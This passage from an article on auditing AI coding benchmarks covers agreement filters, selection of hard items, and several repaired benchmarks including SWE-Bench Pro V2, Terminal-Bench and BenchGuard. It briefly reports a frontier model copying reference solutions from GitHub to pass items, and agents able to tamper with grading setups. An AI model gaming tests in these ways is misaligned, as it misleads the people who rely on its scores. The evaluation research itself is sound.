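If a model is given only the description and its program passes the tests, that is good evidence that the item is answerable. This does not hold if the model had memorized the original code, as GPT-5.2 seems to have done with the `edit_only` parameter in django-14725, or if weak tests accepted a wrong program. Otherwise one solve is enough, whether the model is strong or weak.

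A solve doesn't show that other correct programs would pass. Suppose someone repairs the lost zeros in `dedupe`, so that the tests expect `[1, 3]` and `[0, 2]`, but the description still doesn't specify an order. Programs that sort will pass, and programs that keep the original order will fail. If 30% of attempts sort, ten independent attempts will include at least one pass about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). The item then looks hard but sound, even though its tests reject correct programs.

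Failed attempts are even harder to interpret. All ten attempts at an item can fail because the item is flawed, as happens with good attempts at the original `dedupe`, or because the item is sound but difficult and the attempts are bad.

### What agreement shows

To measure agreement, a pipeline runs all the sampled programs on the same inputs and groups those whose outputs match on every input. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) surveys methods that rely on such groups. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, submits programs from the largest groups. CodeT looks for programs and generated tests that agree with each other. Both choose solutions rather than benchmark items, but like an agreement filter, they rely on the assumption that correct programs behave alike while wrong ones fail in different ways. ClarifyGPT and SpecFix treat a problem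 description as underspecified if the samples fall into several groups.

A benchmark builder can also compare the groups with the reference solution. On `dedupe`, nearly every sample would presumably keep the zero in `[0, 0, 2]`, while the reference solution drops it. That conflict is a strong reason to inspect the item. If some samples sorted their results and others didn't, the builder could also see that the item is missing a requirement about order. Agreement with the reference solution is weaker evidence, because the samples and the reference may share a mistake.

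### Programs that fail together

Engineers relied on agreement between programs long before language models existed. In N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, several people write the same program from one specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments with many versions of a program, now that models have made them easy to write. Some early advocates also wanted to use the method for testing, by running two versions on many inputs and assuming that the output was correct wherever the versions agreed. Filtering benchmark items by agreement relies on the same assumption.

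The assumption holds only if separately written programs rarely fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from a specification that an earlier experiment had helped to debug, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

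Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. Yet on some tests eight programs failed at once. If every program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than any of them actually had, the probability of eight failing together at least once in a million tests would have been only about 1 in 5,000.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working alone still make the same mistakes at the hard points of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

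In the Knight and Leveson experiment, a version counted as failing if any of 241 true-or-false results was wrong, so versions that failed together didn't always give the same wrong answer. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* objects that they misstated the work, which tested only whether versions fail independently. Comparing versions can still expose many faults. But agreement between two programs is weaker evidence than it would be if failures were independent, and ten samples from one model have much more in common than the study's programs, which were written by students at two universities.

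### One model in several roles

The problem gets worse when one model writes the solution, the tests and the review, because the same misreading can appear in all three. AutoCodeGen comes close to this, since DeepSeek models both write and review its items. A model that treats zeros as empty values might write `if x`, choose `[0, 0, 2]` as a test input, and accept the result `[2]` when it reviews the item.

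*On the risk of coding before testing* (July 2026) measures part of this effect. Its experiment started with wrong programs that models had written for three Python benchmarks. It excluded programs that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests and kept at most one program per task, the one that failed the fewest. Five models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault only if the wrong program failed it and the reference solution passed.

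Tests that a model wrote in the same session as the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the description alone. Showing a model both the description and the faulty code was better than showing it the code alone by only 1.9 percentage points on average. This suggests the models mostly followed the code once they had seen it. Asking them to reason step by step or to check their own tests didn't close the gap.

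Coverage would not have revealed the problem, because for all five models the tests from both kinds of session ran more than 95% of the lines on average. The difference probably lies in the expected results, though the study didn't measure their correctness directly.

The 25% is probably lower than models would achieve on an ordinary sample, because the experiment deliberately selected faults that are hard to detect. A fresh session removes the faulty code from the model's context, but the model may still misread the description as it did before. A builder who wants independent expected results should at least generate them in a session that doesn't contain the solution. Using a model from another family is a sensible further precaution, although this experiment didn't test it.

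### Agreement on an underspecified description

ClarifyGPT and similar tools rely on the assumption that an incomplete description makes a model's answers vary. Richter and Papadakis tested this assumption with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. They used the original descriptions from three Python benchmarks and versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model normally wrote ten programs per description.

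Richter and Papadakis call it *semantic collapse* when all of a model's samples for a task give the same output on every test input. The collapse is *detrimental* if none of the samples passes the benchmark's tests. In that case, the samples all implement the same reading of the task, which differs from the one the tests require.

Underspecification made answers vary more. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average inconsistency between samples rose by a factor of 2.79. But on the altered versions of MBPP, a benchmark of short beginner-level functions, all ten samples still behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. Agreement between samples is therefore weak evidence that a description is complete, although disagreement is still a useful warning.

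Detrimental collapse affected 10% to 16% of the original MBPP tasks and 23% to 55% of the altered ones. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 18% to 32% with the original descriptions, and altering them made almost no difference. Its contest problems are hard, so many of these cases are probably shared mistakes in solving the task rather than in understanding it.

One unaltered MBPP task is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimals and strings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's solutions consistently returned the largest number, whether integer or decimal, but the tests require the largest integer. Richter and Papadakis count the model's reading as incorrect because they define the intended behaviour by the benchmark's tests. However, that reading is correct according to the task description, which makes the item defective by that standard.

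A pipeline could catch this item by running the samples against the tests, because ten identical programs that all fail are a good reason to recheck it. An agreement filter that only compares the samples with each other would accept the item.

Taking more samples per task helps reveal different readings, but slowly. If a model gives a different reading with probability *p* on each attempt, *k* samples all miss that reading with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. With ten samples, there is about a 5% chance of missing a reading that the model gives 26% of the time. For a reading it gives 1% of the time, a builder would need about 300 samples per task to get the same chance, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for MBPP's 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. For GPT-4.1-mini, going from 10 samples to 25 lowered detrimental collapse on MBPP from 11.1% to 8.5%. Raising the sampling temperature,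 which makes a model's output more random, from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered it from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost.

Taking more samples from a model won't reveal a reading that the model never produces. Mixing models from different families might, but Richter and Papadakis measured agreement only within each model.

### How selecting hard items concentrates defects

Builders often discard items that current models solve easily, but this filter keeps unanswerable items. The illustrative figures below describe 1,000 generated items, of which 50 are unanswerable, and assume that no model ever passes an unanswerable item.

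| Items kept | Unanswerable | Sound | Share unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| Those that no model solves | 50 | 95 | 34% |
| Those still unsolved after newer models solve 50 more | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Those that at least one model solves | 0 | 855 | 0% |

When 5% of all items are defective, the share among items that no model solves is 34% (50 of 145). That share rises as models improve and solve more of the sound items. Keeping only the solved items removes all 50 unanswerable ones, but also the 95 hardest sound items, which a benchmark builder would most like to keep.

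The same selection would help explain why annotators had generally given higher difficulty ratings to the SWE-bench Verified items that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged.

### AutoCodeBench's scores at each stage

AutoCodeGen's difficulty filter is less strict than the one in this example, since it drops only items that a weaker model solves in all ten attempts. Chou and colleagues tracked its effect on a sample of 3,600 items in six languages. The first three columns of figures are average scores in percent, and the last is the score after the critic divided by the score before it.

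| Model | All generated items | Easy items removed | After the critic | Rise at the critic stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.4 | 31.6 | 38.7 | × 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.9 | 28.7 | 36.2 | × 1.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 47.1 | 25.7 | 31.6 | × 1.23 |
| o3 | 46.4 | 28.1 | 34.9 | × 1.24 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 39.9 | 17.1 | 22.0 | × 1.29 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 51.4 to 31.6 at the first filter, so the filter must have removed at least 29% of the items, even if the model had solved every discarded one. The filter kept all the items that no model can pass, so their share grew by a factor of at least 1.4. This increase is much smaller than the jump from 5% to 34%, but in the same direction.

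The critic partly reversed this. It seems to have removed mostly items that the models failed. Removing items at random would have left the scores roughly unchanged. Removing only items that every model failed would have multiplied all five scores by the same factor, and the actual factors are close together. The critic must have discarded at least 22% of the remaining items to raise Qwen's score as much as it did.

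The higher scores could mean that the critic removed broken items, or that it rejected sound items because they were hard to follow. Pass rates alone can't separate the two explanations. The critic also missed some broken items, since human annotators later rejected about one in eight of the items they checked.

### The items nobody solved

Chou and colleagues also report the share of AutoCodeBench items that at least one model solved. In the original 2025 evaluation, this share was 74.8%, which leaves about 990 of the 3,920 items unsolved. They see the gap between this share and the best single model's score as a sign that models have complementary strengths and could learn from each other.

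Chou and colleagues later tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the best single score rose from 52.4% to 55.4%. The share of items solved by at least one model rose by only half a point (about 20 items), to 75.3%. If most of the unsolved items were merely hard, better models should have solved more of them. The small rise suggests that many are defective but doesn't prove it, since the newer models may have had the same weaknesses as the older ones.

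Annotators rejected 12.4% of the items in the six languages they checked, which allows a rough estimate of the share of unsolved items that were defective. The paper gives a combined ceiling of 66.9% for these languages, while the later results by language average about 71%. If every rejected item was also unsolved, defective items made up 37% of the unsolved ones by the first figure and 43% by the second. Models probably passed some of the rejected items, which would lower the share, but the annotators followed lenient rules and probably missed some defects, which would raise it. The illustrative 34% is therefore plausible for a real benchmark.

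The ceiling also varies widely by language. In the later results, it is 97.5% for Elixir and 53.8% for PHP. Chou and colleagues note that the weaker model does poorly in less common languages, so the difficulty filter leaves many easy items in those languages. Elixir may therefore have kept most of its sound items, while PHP may have lost many, leaving a higher proportion of bad ones. The PHP items were also translated from JavaScript, and poor translation could explain some of the difference.

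### AutoCodeBench-Lite

Chou and colleagues also released a smaller version, AutoCodeBench-Lite, with 1,586 items. They counted how many of the evaluated models had solved each item, discarded items that fewer than two models had solved, and filled the set from the rest, starting with those that the fewest models had solved.

Requiring two solves removes items like the original `dedupe` and gives some protection against a lucky pass. Lite also separates models more clearly than the full benchmark does. Claude Opus 4.1 scores 69.9% on Lite, 7.9 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, compared with a lead of 4.3 points on the full benchmark.

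The two solves may not be independent, however. The results list some models twice, once with extended reasoning and once without, and include several sizes of Qwen3. Two solves can therefore come from the same model or from closely related models that misread the task in the same way.

Starting with the least-solved items can also select flawed ones. An item that only two or three models pass may be difficult, but its tests may also require an arbitrary choice that few models made, or be weak enough to let an occasional wrong program through. For example, the version of `dedupe` with repaired zeros and an unstated order would be a strong candidate for Lite if only a few models sorted their output.

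The rule also makes the benchmark depend on the models used to select its items. Lite omits items that only one of those models solved, so it gives no credit for an ability that only one model had. It also omits sound items that none of them solved, even if a later model could solve them. Because solve counts differ between languages, Lite loses the full benchmark's even balance, with 106 Racket items but only 57 JavaScript items.

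For AutoCodeInstruct, a training set from the same pipeline, Chou and colleagues set a stricter lower limit on the solve rate. They kept only items that DeepSeek-V3 solved in 40% to 80% of repeated attempts, partly to ensure that the items were solvable. A lower limit this high makes more sense for training than for a benchmark, which would lose its hardest items.

### Does the pipeline favour its own family?

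A model may do better on items that its own family wrote, because it is likely to interpret a vague description as the author model did. Chou and colleagues used only DeepSeek models to build their items, so that the process wouldn't favour any other family. They expected that using DeepSeek-V3 as author and DeepSeek-R1 as critic would give DeepSeek models an advantage, and they hoped that a third DeepSeek model, used as the difficulty filter, would offset it by removing items that DeepSeek models solve easily.

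Chou and colleagues used the stage scores to test for favouritism towards DeepSeek. The difficulty filter lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 21.4 points and o3's by 18.3, which moved DeepSeek-V3 from third place to fourth. The critic stage then raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 7.5 points, the largest gain, but it raised the scores of o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than DeepSeek-V3's. The researchers were surprised by this and conclude that any favouritism is probably minimal.

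The gains are mostly unsurprising when expressed as ratios. Removing items that every model fails adds more points to a higher score, and the critic stage multiplied the scores of DeepSeek-V3, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by nearly the same factor. The factor was slightly larger for DeepSeek-R1, but it was largest for Qwen, which comes from another company. There is therefore little sign that the critic stage favoured DeepSeek's models.

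The test can't rule out that the items favour DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek-V3 had already written them before the first measurement. In that measurement it scored 47.1, slightly above o3's 46.4, even though o3 reasons at length before answering and DeepSeek-V3 doesn't. That could be because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the items or simply because it is a strong model. Finding out would require grading the same five models on both these items and a second set written by another family's models.

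## Ways to find out whether an item can be answered correctly

Pass rates and agreement between models can only suggest which items need a closer look. Finding out whether an item is sound requires comparing its description with its tests and reference solution. A person or a model can do this by solving the item from the description or by reading the parts side by side. If the description is written in formal logic, a proof can also show that the parts conflict.

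### Blind re-implementation

In *blind re-implementation*, a programmer solves an item without seeing the tests or the reference solution. The programmer may use the description, the environment and any starting code, since a model under test would have them too. The builder then runs the tests on the new program.

A pass means the same as any other solve. If the program fails, a reviewer takes an input on which it failed and checks whether the description rules out the program's output. If it does, the programmer made a mistake. Otherwise, the item is defective.

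Suppose a programmer receives the signature of `dedupe` and the sentence "Return the list without duplicates.", and writes this:

```python
def dedupe(items: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))
```

This solution keeps the first copy of each value and preserves the order. For `[3, 1, 3]`, it returns `[3, 1]`, but the first test expects `[1, 3]`. The description allows either order, so the test adds a requirement. For `[0, 0, 2]`, the solution returns `[0, 2]`, but the second test expects `[2]`. The description calls for removing duplicates, not zeros, so the expected value is wrong, and so is the reference solution that produced it.

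One short program exposed both defects in an item that had passed compilation, type-checking and a run of its own reference solution. The builder has to run the two assertions separately. If they are in the same test function, Python stops at the first failure, and the builder won't see the lost zeros until someone fixes the order.

A different programmer might have written `sorted(set(items))`, which passes the first test and reveals only the lost zeros. If 30% of programmers sort, one blind solver misses the order defect 30% of the time, and three solvers all miss it less than 3% of the time. Blind re-implementation is more likely to catch this defect than a solve-rate filter, because a reviewer investigates every failure.

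### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan and colleagues used this method on a large scale for SWE-Bench Pro V2, which they released in October 2026. They reviewed all 731 public items of the original benchmark. After two rounds of earlier repairs, they ran two audits to choose items for expert review:

- In the *artifact audit*, a model compared each description with the tests and the reference patch without running anything. A human auditor reviewed its flags, which covered 161 items.
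- In the *failure audit*, four agent configurations attempted every item. A model then read each failed attempt and judged whether the agent or the item was at fault. It flagged 54 items, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed.

Together the audits flagged 200 items. Twenty-three engineers, each working in a language they write professionally, spent 404 hours checking them, about two hours per item. They recorded whether each claim was correct and cited the line that supported their decision. High-priority flags received a second, independent review. Claims that a description gave away the solution were the least reliable, accounting for 26 of the 45 items whose flags the engineers rejected.

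After a final review of the whole benchmark, the team edited another 340 items. In total, the team repaired 391 items and discarded 89, which left 642. The table counts each of the 480 repaired or discarded items once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The description gives away details of the tests or solution | 18 | 4 |
| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
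| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| The tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading setup or container decides the result | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 items make up 66% of the benchmark, but descriptions and tests disagreed less often than that. For 223 of the repaired items, the only item-specific change was to grading files, for example to run the tests of one package instead of the whole repository. The first four rows cover 212 items, or 29%, close to the share that OpenAI had judged defective. Dan and colleagues also made the shared grading setup harder to tamper with, because an agent that can manipulate it may pass an item without solving it.

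One repaired item comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for known vulnerabilities. The task is to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test includes an application at `/System/Applications/Sample.app` whose name the program can't read, and passes only if the program reports `Sample`. The original description didn't say to remove the `.app` ending. Two of the agent configurations fell back to the folder name, as the description instructed, and reported `Sample.app`. No attempt passed before the repair. The repair kept the hidden test the same, but the new description says to remove the ending and to leave unreadable fields empty. All five systems that then tried the item solved it.

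### Why the descriptions never follow wrong tests

If a hidden test checked behaviour that the reference patch added, the engineers had to state that behaviour in the description, though not how the patch implemented it. They never rewrote a description to match a wrong test or edited a test to match a description. They discarded any item whose tests were at fault.

In an item from the webclients project, for instance, the description declares an argument of type `Element`, but the test passes a `Document`. Changing one word in the description would have made the two agree, but the description would then have been fitted to a faulty test, and the fault would no longer have been visible in the finished item. Loosening a test creates a different problem because it changes what the benchmark measures.

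The rule would allow an engineer to add "in ascending order" to the description of `dedupe`, because sorted output is a reasonable thing to ask for. It would forbid adding "and leave out zeros", which would also make the item consistent but whose only purpose would be to justify a mistake. The rule would therefore require discarding `dedupe`.

This strictness loses some items that better tests could have saved. The engineers didn't write new tests, so they discarded 33 items whose tests were insufficient. Such losses matter more for a benchmark built from a limited supply of repository changes than for a pipeline that can generate replacements.

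A second engineer, who had seen neither the original item nor the reference patch, then tried to solve the task from each revised description. The edit went into the release only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests.

The later results suggest that the repairs worked. At least one frontier model solves each of the 642 items, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of them, so the tests can be rejecting few correct solutions, at least among those that strong models write. The models may have remembered some of the fixes, which were public before the models existed. Neither high scores nor a successful blind re-implementation can show whether the tests accept wrong programs.

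### Reading an item and solving it

The 39 items that only the failure audit flagged suggest that reviewers can miss defects when they only read an item. For example, a reviewer may accept a test that expects `[1, 3]` and not notice that the task also allows `[3, 1]` until a program returns it.

*VADE* (2026), which describes a system that builds agent tasks from professional sources, compares reproducing a reference analysis with reading it. One step of its pipeline independently reproduces the reference analysis for each task, and this had exposed a number of defects. When model inspectors took the place of that step and read the analyses instead, they identified 57% of those defects and missed 32% completely. For the rest, they raised a concern about the right part of the task but described the wrong problem.

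The inspectors did worst when the reference analysis was consistent but the grading rejected another reasonable answer that the evidence also supported. They missed 16 of these 28 defects. The comparison favours reproduction because it includes only defects found by reproduction, and reading may catch others. It is still good evidence that a careful reader often fails to think of the alternative solution that would expose a false fail.

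A model can also solve the items, which is much cheaper than hiring engineers, but it must not be able to see the reference solution. During an earlier round of the SWE-Bench Pro repair, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 items it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those items. The solver therefore needs a closed network, and new items are safer because the model may remember old ones.

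### BenchGuard

Reading is still worth doing because it costs so little. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, present BenchGuard, a tool that combines simple static checks with a model's reading of the whole item. The model receives the description, the reference solution, the grading script and the environment's configuration in a single prompt, and works through them in six steps:

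1. Work out from the description what the solver must produce.
2. Trace the reference solution and compare it with the description.
3. Trace the grading script and look for valid answers that it would reject.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the description.
5. Look for wrong paths, missing packages and similar faults in the environment.
6. Merge findings that a single repair would fix, and report the rest with line numbers, a severity and a confidence score.

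In the fourth step, the model has to separate details that a solver can look up, such as the column names in a data file, from choices that a solver can't know, such as a statistical threshold. Only the second kind counts as an omission.

Tu and colleagues first applied BenchGuard to ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks. One task description specifies the file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. Another requires a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecules, but the grading script looks for the name "Foscarnet". The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 defects that several rounds of human review had missed.

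Those 12 aren't a fair test of BenchGuard, because BenchGuard found them. A better test uses 50 bioinformatics tasks from BIXBench. Independent experts had revised 17 of them, and Tu and colleagues split the revisions into 24 issues. In the table, an issue counts as found only if the model identified the same cause as the experts.

| Auditor | Issues found, of 24 | Findings to review | Cost for 50 items |
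|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

The best single model found just over half of the issues. All five models together found 20 issues at about 29 cents per item, and the whole audit took less than 12 minutes. Keeping only the issues that at least three models found would have saved reviewing time but reduced the total to 11.

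Of the 383 findings, 272 did not match an expert's revision even partly. Tu and colleagues sorted these in under an hour. Many were complaints about the grading that didn't show it harmed anyone, objections to a defensible scientific choice, or requests for information that the environment already supplied. But 24 findings, across five tasks, described what look like real contradictions. In one of these tasks, the reference solution silently drops two samples that the description never mentions. All five models noticed this, but the experts had not. The experts' revisions are therefore an incomplete standard, and these figures exclude any defects that both the experts and the models missed.

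Giving the model an agent's attempt alongside the item can help it find defects. On ScienceAgentBench, this raised the number of confirmed defects GPT-5.4 identified from 7 to 10 out of 12. The effect on BIXBench was mixed, perhaps because the models there saw only summaries of the attempts instead of complete programs.

One of BenchGuard's rules is poorly suited to generated items. If a problem could lie in either the description or the reference solution, the model must attribute it to the description unless the solution is objectively wrong. Tu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that reference solutions usually come from existing code and are more complete than the instructions. In a pipeline like AutoCodeGen, however, the reference solution is newly written, and there may be no independent reason to think it is correct. An auditor that applied the rule too readily might respond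 to `dedupe` dropping zeros by proposing that the description ask for zeros to be dropped.

### The Terminal-Bench audit

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, added execution and past attempts to the audit. They worked on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose 89 tasks had gone through human review, model review and attempts to cheat before release. Within months, users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. Three agents handled each task in turn:

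1. An evidence agent collected the task's files, records of earlier attempts and reports from users.
2. An auditor chose a type of defect, or none, and proposed a repair.
3. A verifier ran the reference solution, challenged the auditor's label and checked whether the repair addressed the cause.

The agents could only propose changes, and the benchmark's maintainers decided which to accept. This review matters because some proposed repairs left the underlying problem in place, for example by loosening a pattern until the rejected output passed.

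The result was Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repaired 28 tasks, some with more than one defect. In 57% of them, the description and the tests disagreed. For example, the tests for `query-optimize` required the solver to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, but the description omitted this requirement. In 43%, something outside the task had changed since its release, such as a package version or a website. Such an item may have been answerable when its builder checked it, and rerunning the reference solution catches this kind of defect more reliably than asking a model to read the files. In 29%, the limits on memory, time or other resources were too tight.

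On five of the repaired tasks, agents' pass rates rose from at most 15% to over 50%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. Across 19 agents, scores changed by up to 12 percentage points and ranks by up to three places, although the overall order stayed much the same.

The workflow flagged 35 tasks, and 20 of them (57.1%) were on the final list of repairs. It missed eight of the 28 repaired tasks, finding 71.4% of them. Buchanan and colleagues point out that the workflow had helped to produce the list, so these figures don't measure independent discovery.

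They also tried the workflow on 34 randomly chosen tasks from a development version of Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 benchmarks. The Harbor team reviewed all 34 by hand and confirmed 12 of the 14 the workflow had flagged. The workflow missed other problems, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible correct answers. The sample is small, but the test is fairer because people also checked the tasks the workflow had passed.

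### Flagging an item for the wrong reason

Suppose an auditor flags `dedupe` because the description doesn't say what to do with an empty list. The item is defective, so a simple count of correct flags would include this one. But a builder who acted on the finding would add a sentence about empty lists and leave both real defects in place.

*Can LLMs Detect Benchmark Defects?* introduces Task Verification Bench, a collection of defects that benchmark creators acknowledged when they updated their benchmarks. An agent sees only the original item and has to identify the defect that the creators later repaired. Counting any flag on a defective item as a detection overstated the share of defects found by up to 54 percentage points. When the agent had to identify the repaired defect, GPT-5.4 running in Codex found between 35% and 60% of the defects in SWE-bench and two parts of Terminal-Bench.

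The study also found that GPT-5.4 tended to attribute failures to its own code when it could run the tests. Gemini was less prone to this. A pipeline that uses a model as a blind solver should therefore not rely on the same model to explain why its solutions failed. A separate reviewer can compare the rejected output with the description.

Counting findings that nobody has confirmed by running a program can also inflate the number of defects. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, another agent benchmark. For 27 tasks, they had a program that showed the grader accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a correct one. Including findings from reading alone raised the count to 62. Some of the additional 35 tasks may well be defective, but a builder should look for a program that demonstrates the fault before discarding them.

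### Proving that an item is defective

If a description consists of logical statements, a computer can check a proof that it is flawed. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of this kind by translating 43 software projects into Lean, a language for writing both code and proofs. Each item has a reference solution and formal *specifications*, statements that a correct program must satisfy. The benchmark has 2,705 specifications in total. Agents must prove that the specifications hold either for the reference solution or, in a second mode, for a program they write themselves.

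An agent that can't find a proof may be facing a false statement, so Vero also accepts proofs that the item itself is defective. Write *r* for the reference solution and *S*₁, …, *Sₙ* for the specifications. An agent may prove any of the following:

- **The reference solution violates a specification:** ¬(*S*₁(*r*) ∧ … ∧ *Sₙ*(*r*)). If a specification for `dedupe` requires every input value to appear in the result, the input `[0]` proves the violation.
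- **No program can satisfy some specification:** ¬∃*p* *Sᵢ*(*p*). An example would be a requirement that the result contain every input value and always be shorter than the input. For `[3, 1]`, that is impossible.
- **Specifications contradict each other:** a program exists for each one alone, but none satisfies them all. One specification might require each value once in order of first appearance, and another might require ascending order. For `[3, 1]`, no result meets both.

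Type-checking and a successful build can miss all three defects. Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that human reviewers had missed, and counterexamples from the proofs helped with the repairs.

A checked proof rules out the false alarms that are common in other audits, but it can be hard to find. The strongest agent completed only 27 of the 43 projects when it had to write both code and proofs, and it left about 13% of the specifications unproved. If nobody has proved a specification or its negation, it may be sound but hard to prove, or it may have a defect that no agent has demonstrated.

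A proof also doesn't show that the specification matches what its author meant. If a model reads the faulty `dedupe` and writes the specification "the result contains every non-zero value once", the reference solution satisfies it, and no proof will reveal a problem. A specification can also omit something that matters. In five cases, agents working on Vero replaced a reference algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met every specification. Those programs were correct, but if speed had mattered, the specifications would not have required it. Ye and colleagues accept this limit and had people review every specification.

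### How often reviewers agree

Most of these procedures end with human review, and reviewers differ. In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 307 coding tasks with both functional and security tests. Three people with experience in software and security rated a sample by answering nine yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the description was clear, the functional tests were correct and the security tests covered the important behaviour. A case counted as valid only if all nine answers were yes.

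All three raters agreed 94.7% of the time on the individual questions, but only 63.5% of the time on whether the whole case was valid. Most of this gap arises because each case has nine questions. If disagreements on them were independent, the raters would agree on all nine in about 61% of cases. One reviewer's approval of a whole item is therefore weaker evidence than one might expect from the agreement on single questions. A builder who records the answers separately can see what the reviewers disagree about. In this study, they disagreed most often about whether the functional tests were correct.

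Raters can agree almost perfectly that a description is clear and still overlook missing details. The three raters gave the same answer 99.7% of the time on whether the description defined its inputs and outputs, and they seem almost always to have answered yes. Yet when Patir and colleagues examined 15 functional failures by models, 14 involved output in the wrong form, such as an unexpected JSON wrapper, or a similar interface mismatch. They concluded that the descriptions did not fully specify how to call the program. The raters could see the tests, which makes a missing detail easy to overlook. Asking one rater to write a program before seeing the tests would have tested clarity better than asking all three whether the description was clear.

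### Publishing the audit

Users of a benchmark usually see a score and learn little about any of this work. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The published record should include:

- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed;
- which interface details and other unstated requirements the tests assume;
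- what the builders did to limit leaks into training data;
- how much uncertainty remains;
- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the benchmark contains or how it was checked. OpenAI's audits of public benchmarks also fall short of the proposal. The company published its conclusions but no verdicts for individual items, so other researchers can't recheck its decisions or exclude the defective items and recalculate scores.

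Dan and colleagues likewise recommend numbered versions and the release of all grades, and Buchanan and colleagues want a public record of every change. Keeping such a record would be easy for a generated benchmark, since the pipeline already logs each item. The record would need to include how defects were found as well as how many there were. A team that has engineers re-implement its items will find more defects than one that has a model read them, so its benchmark could look worse because it was audited more thoroughly.
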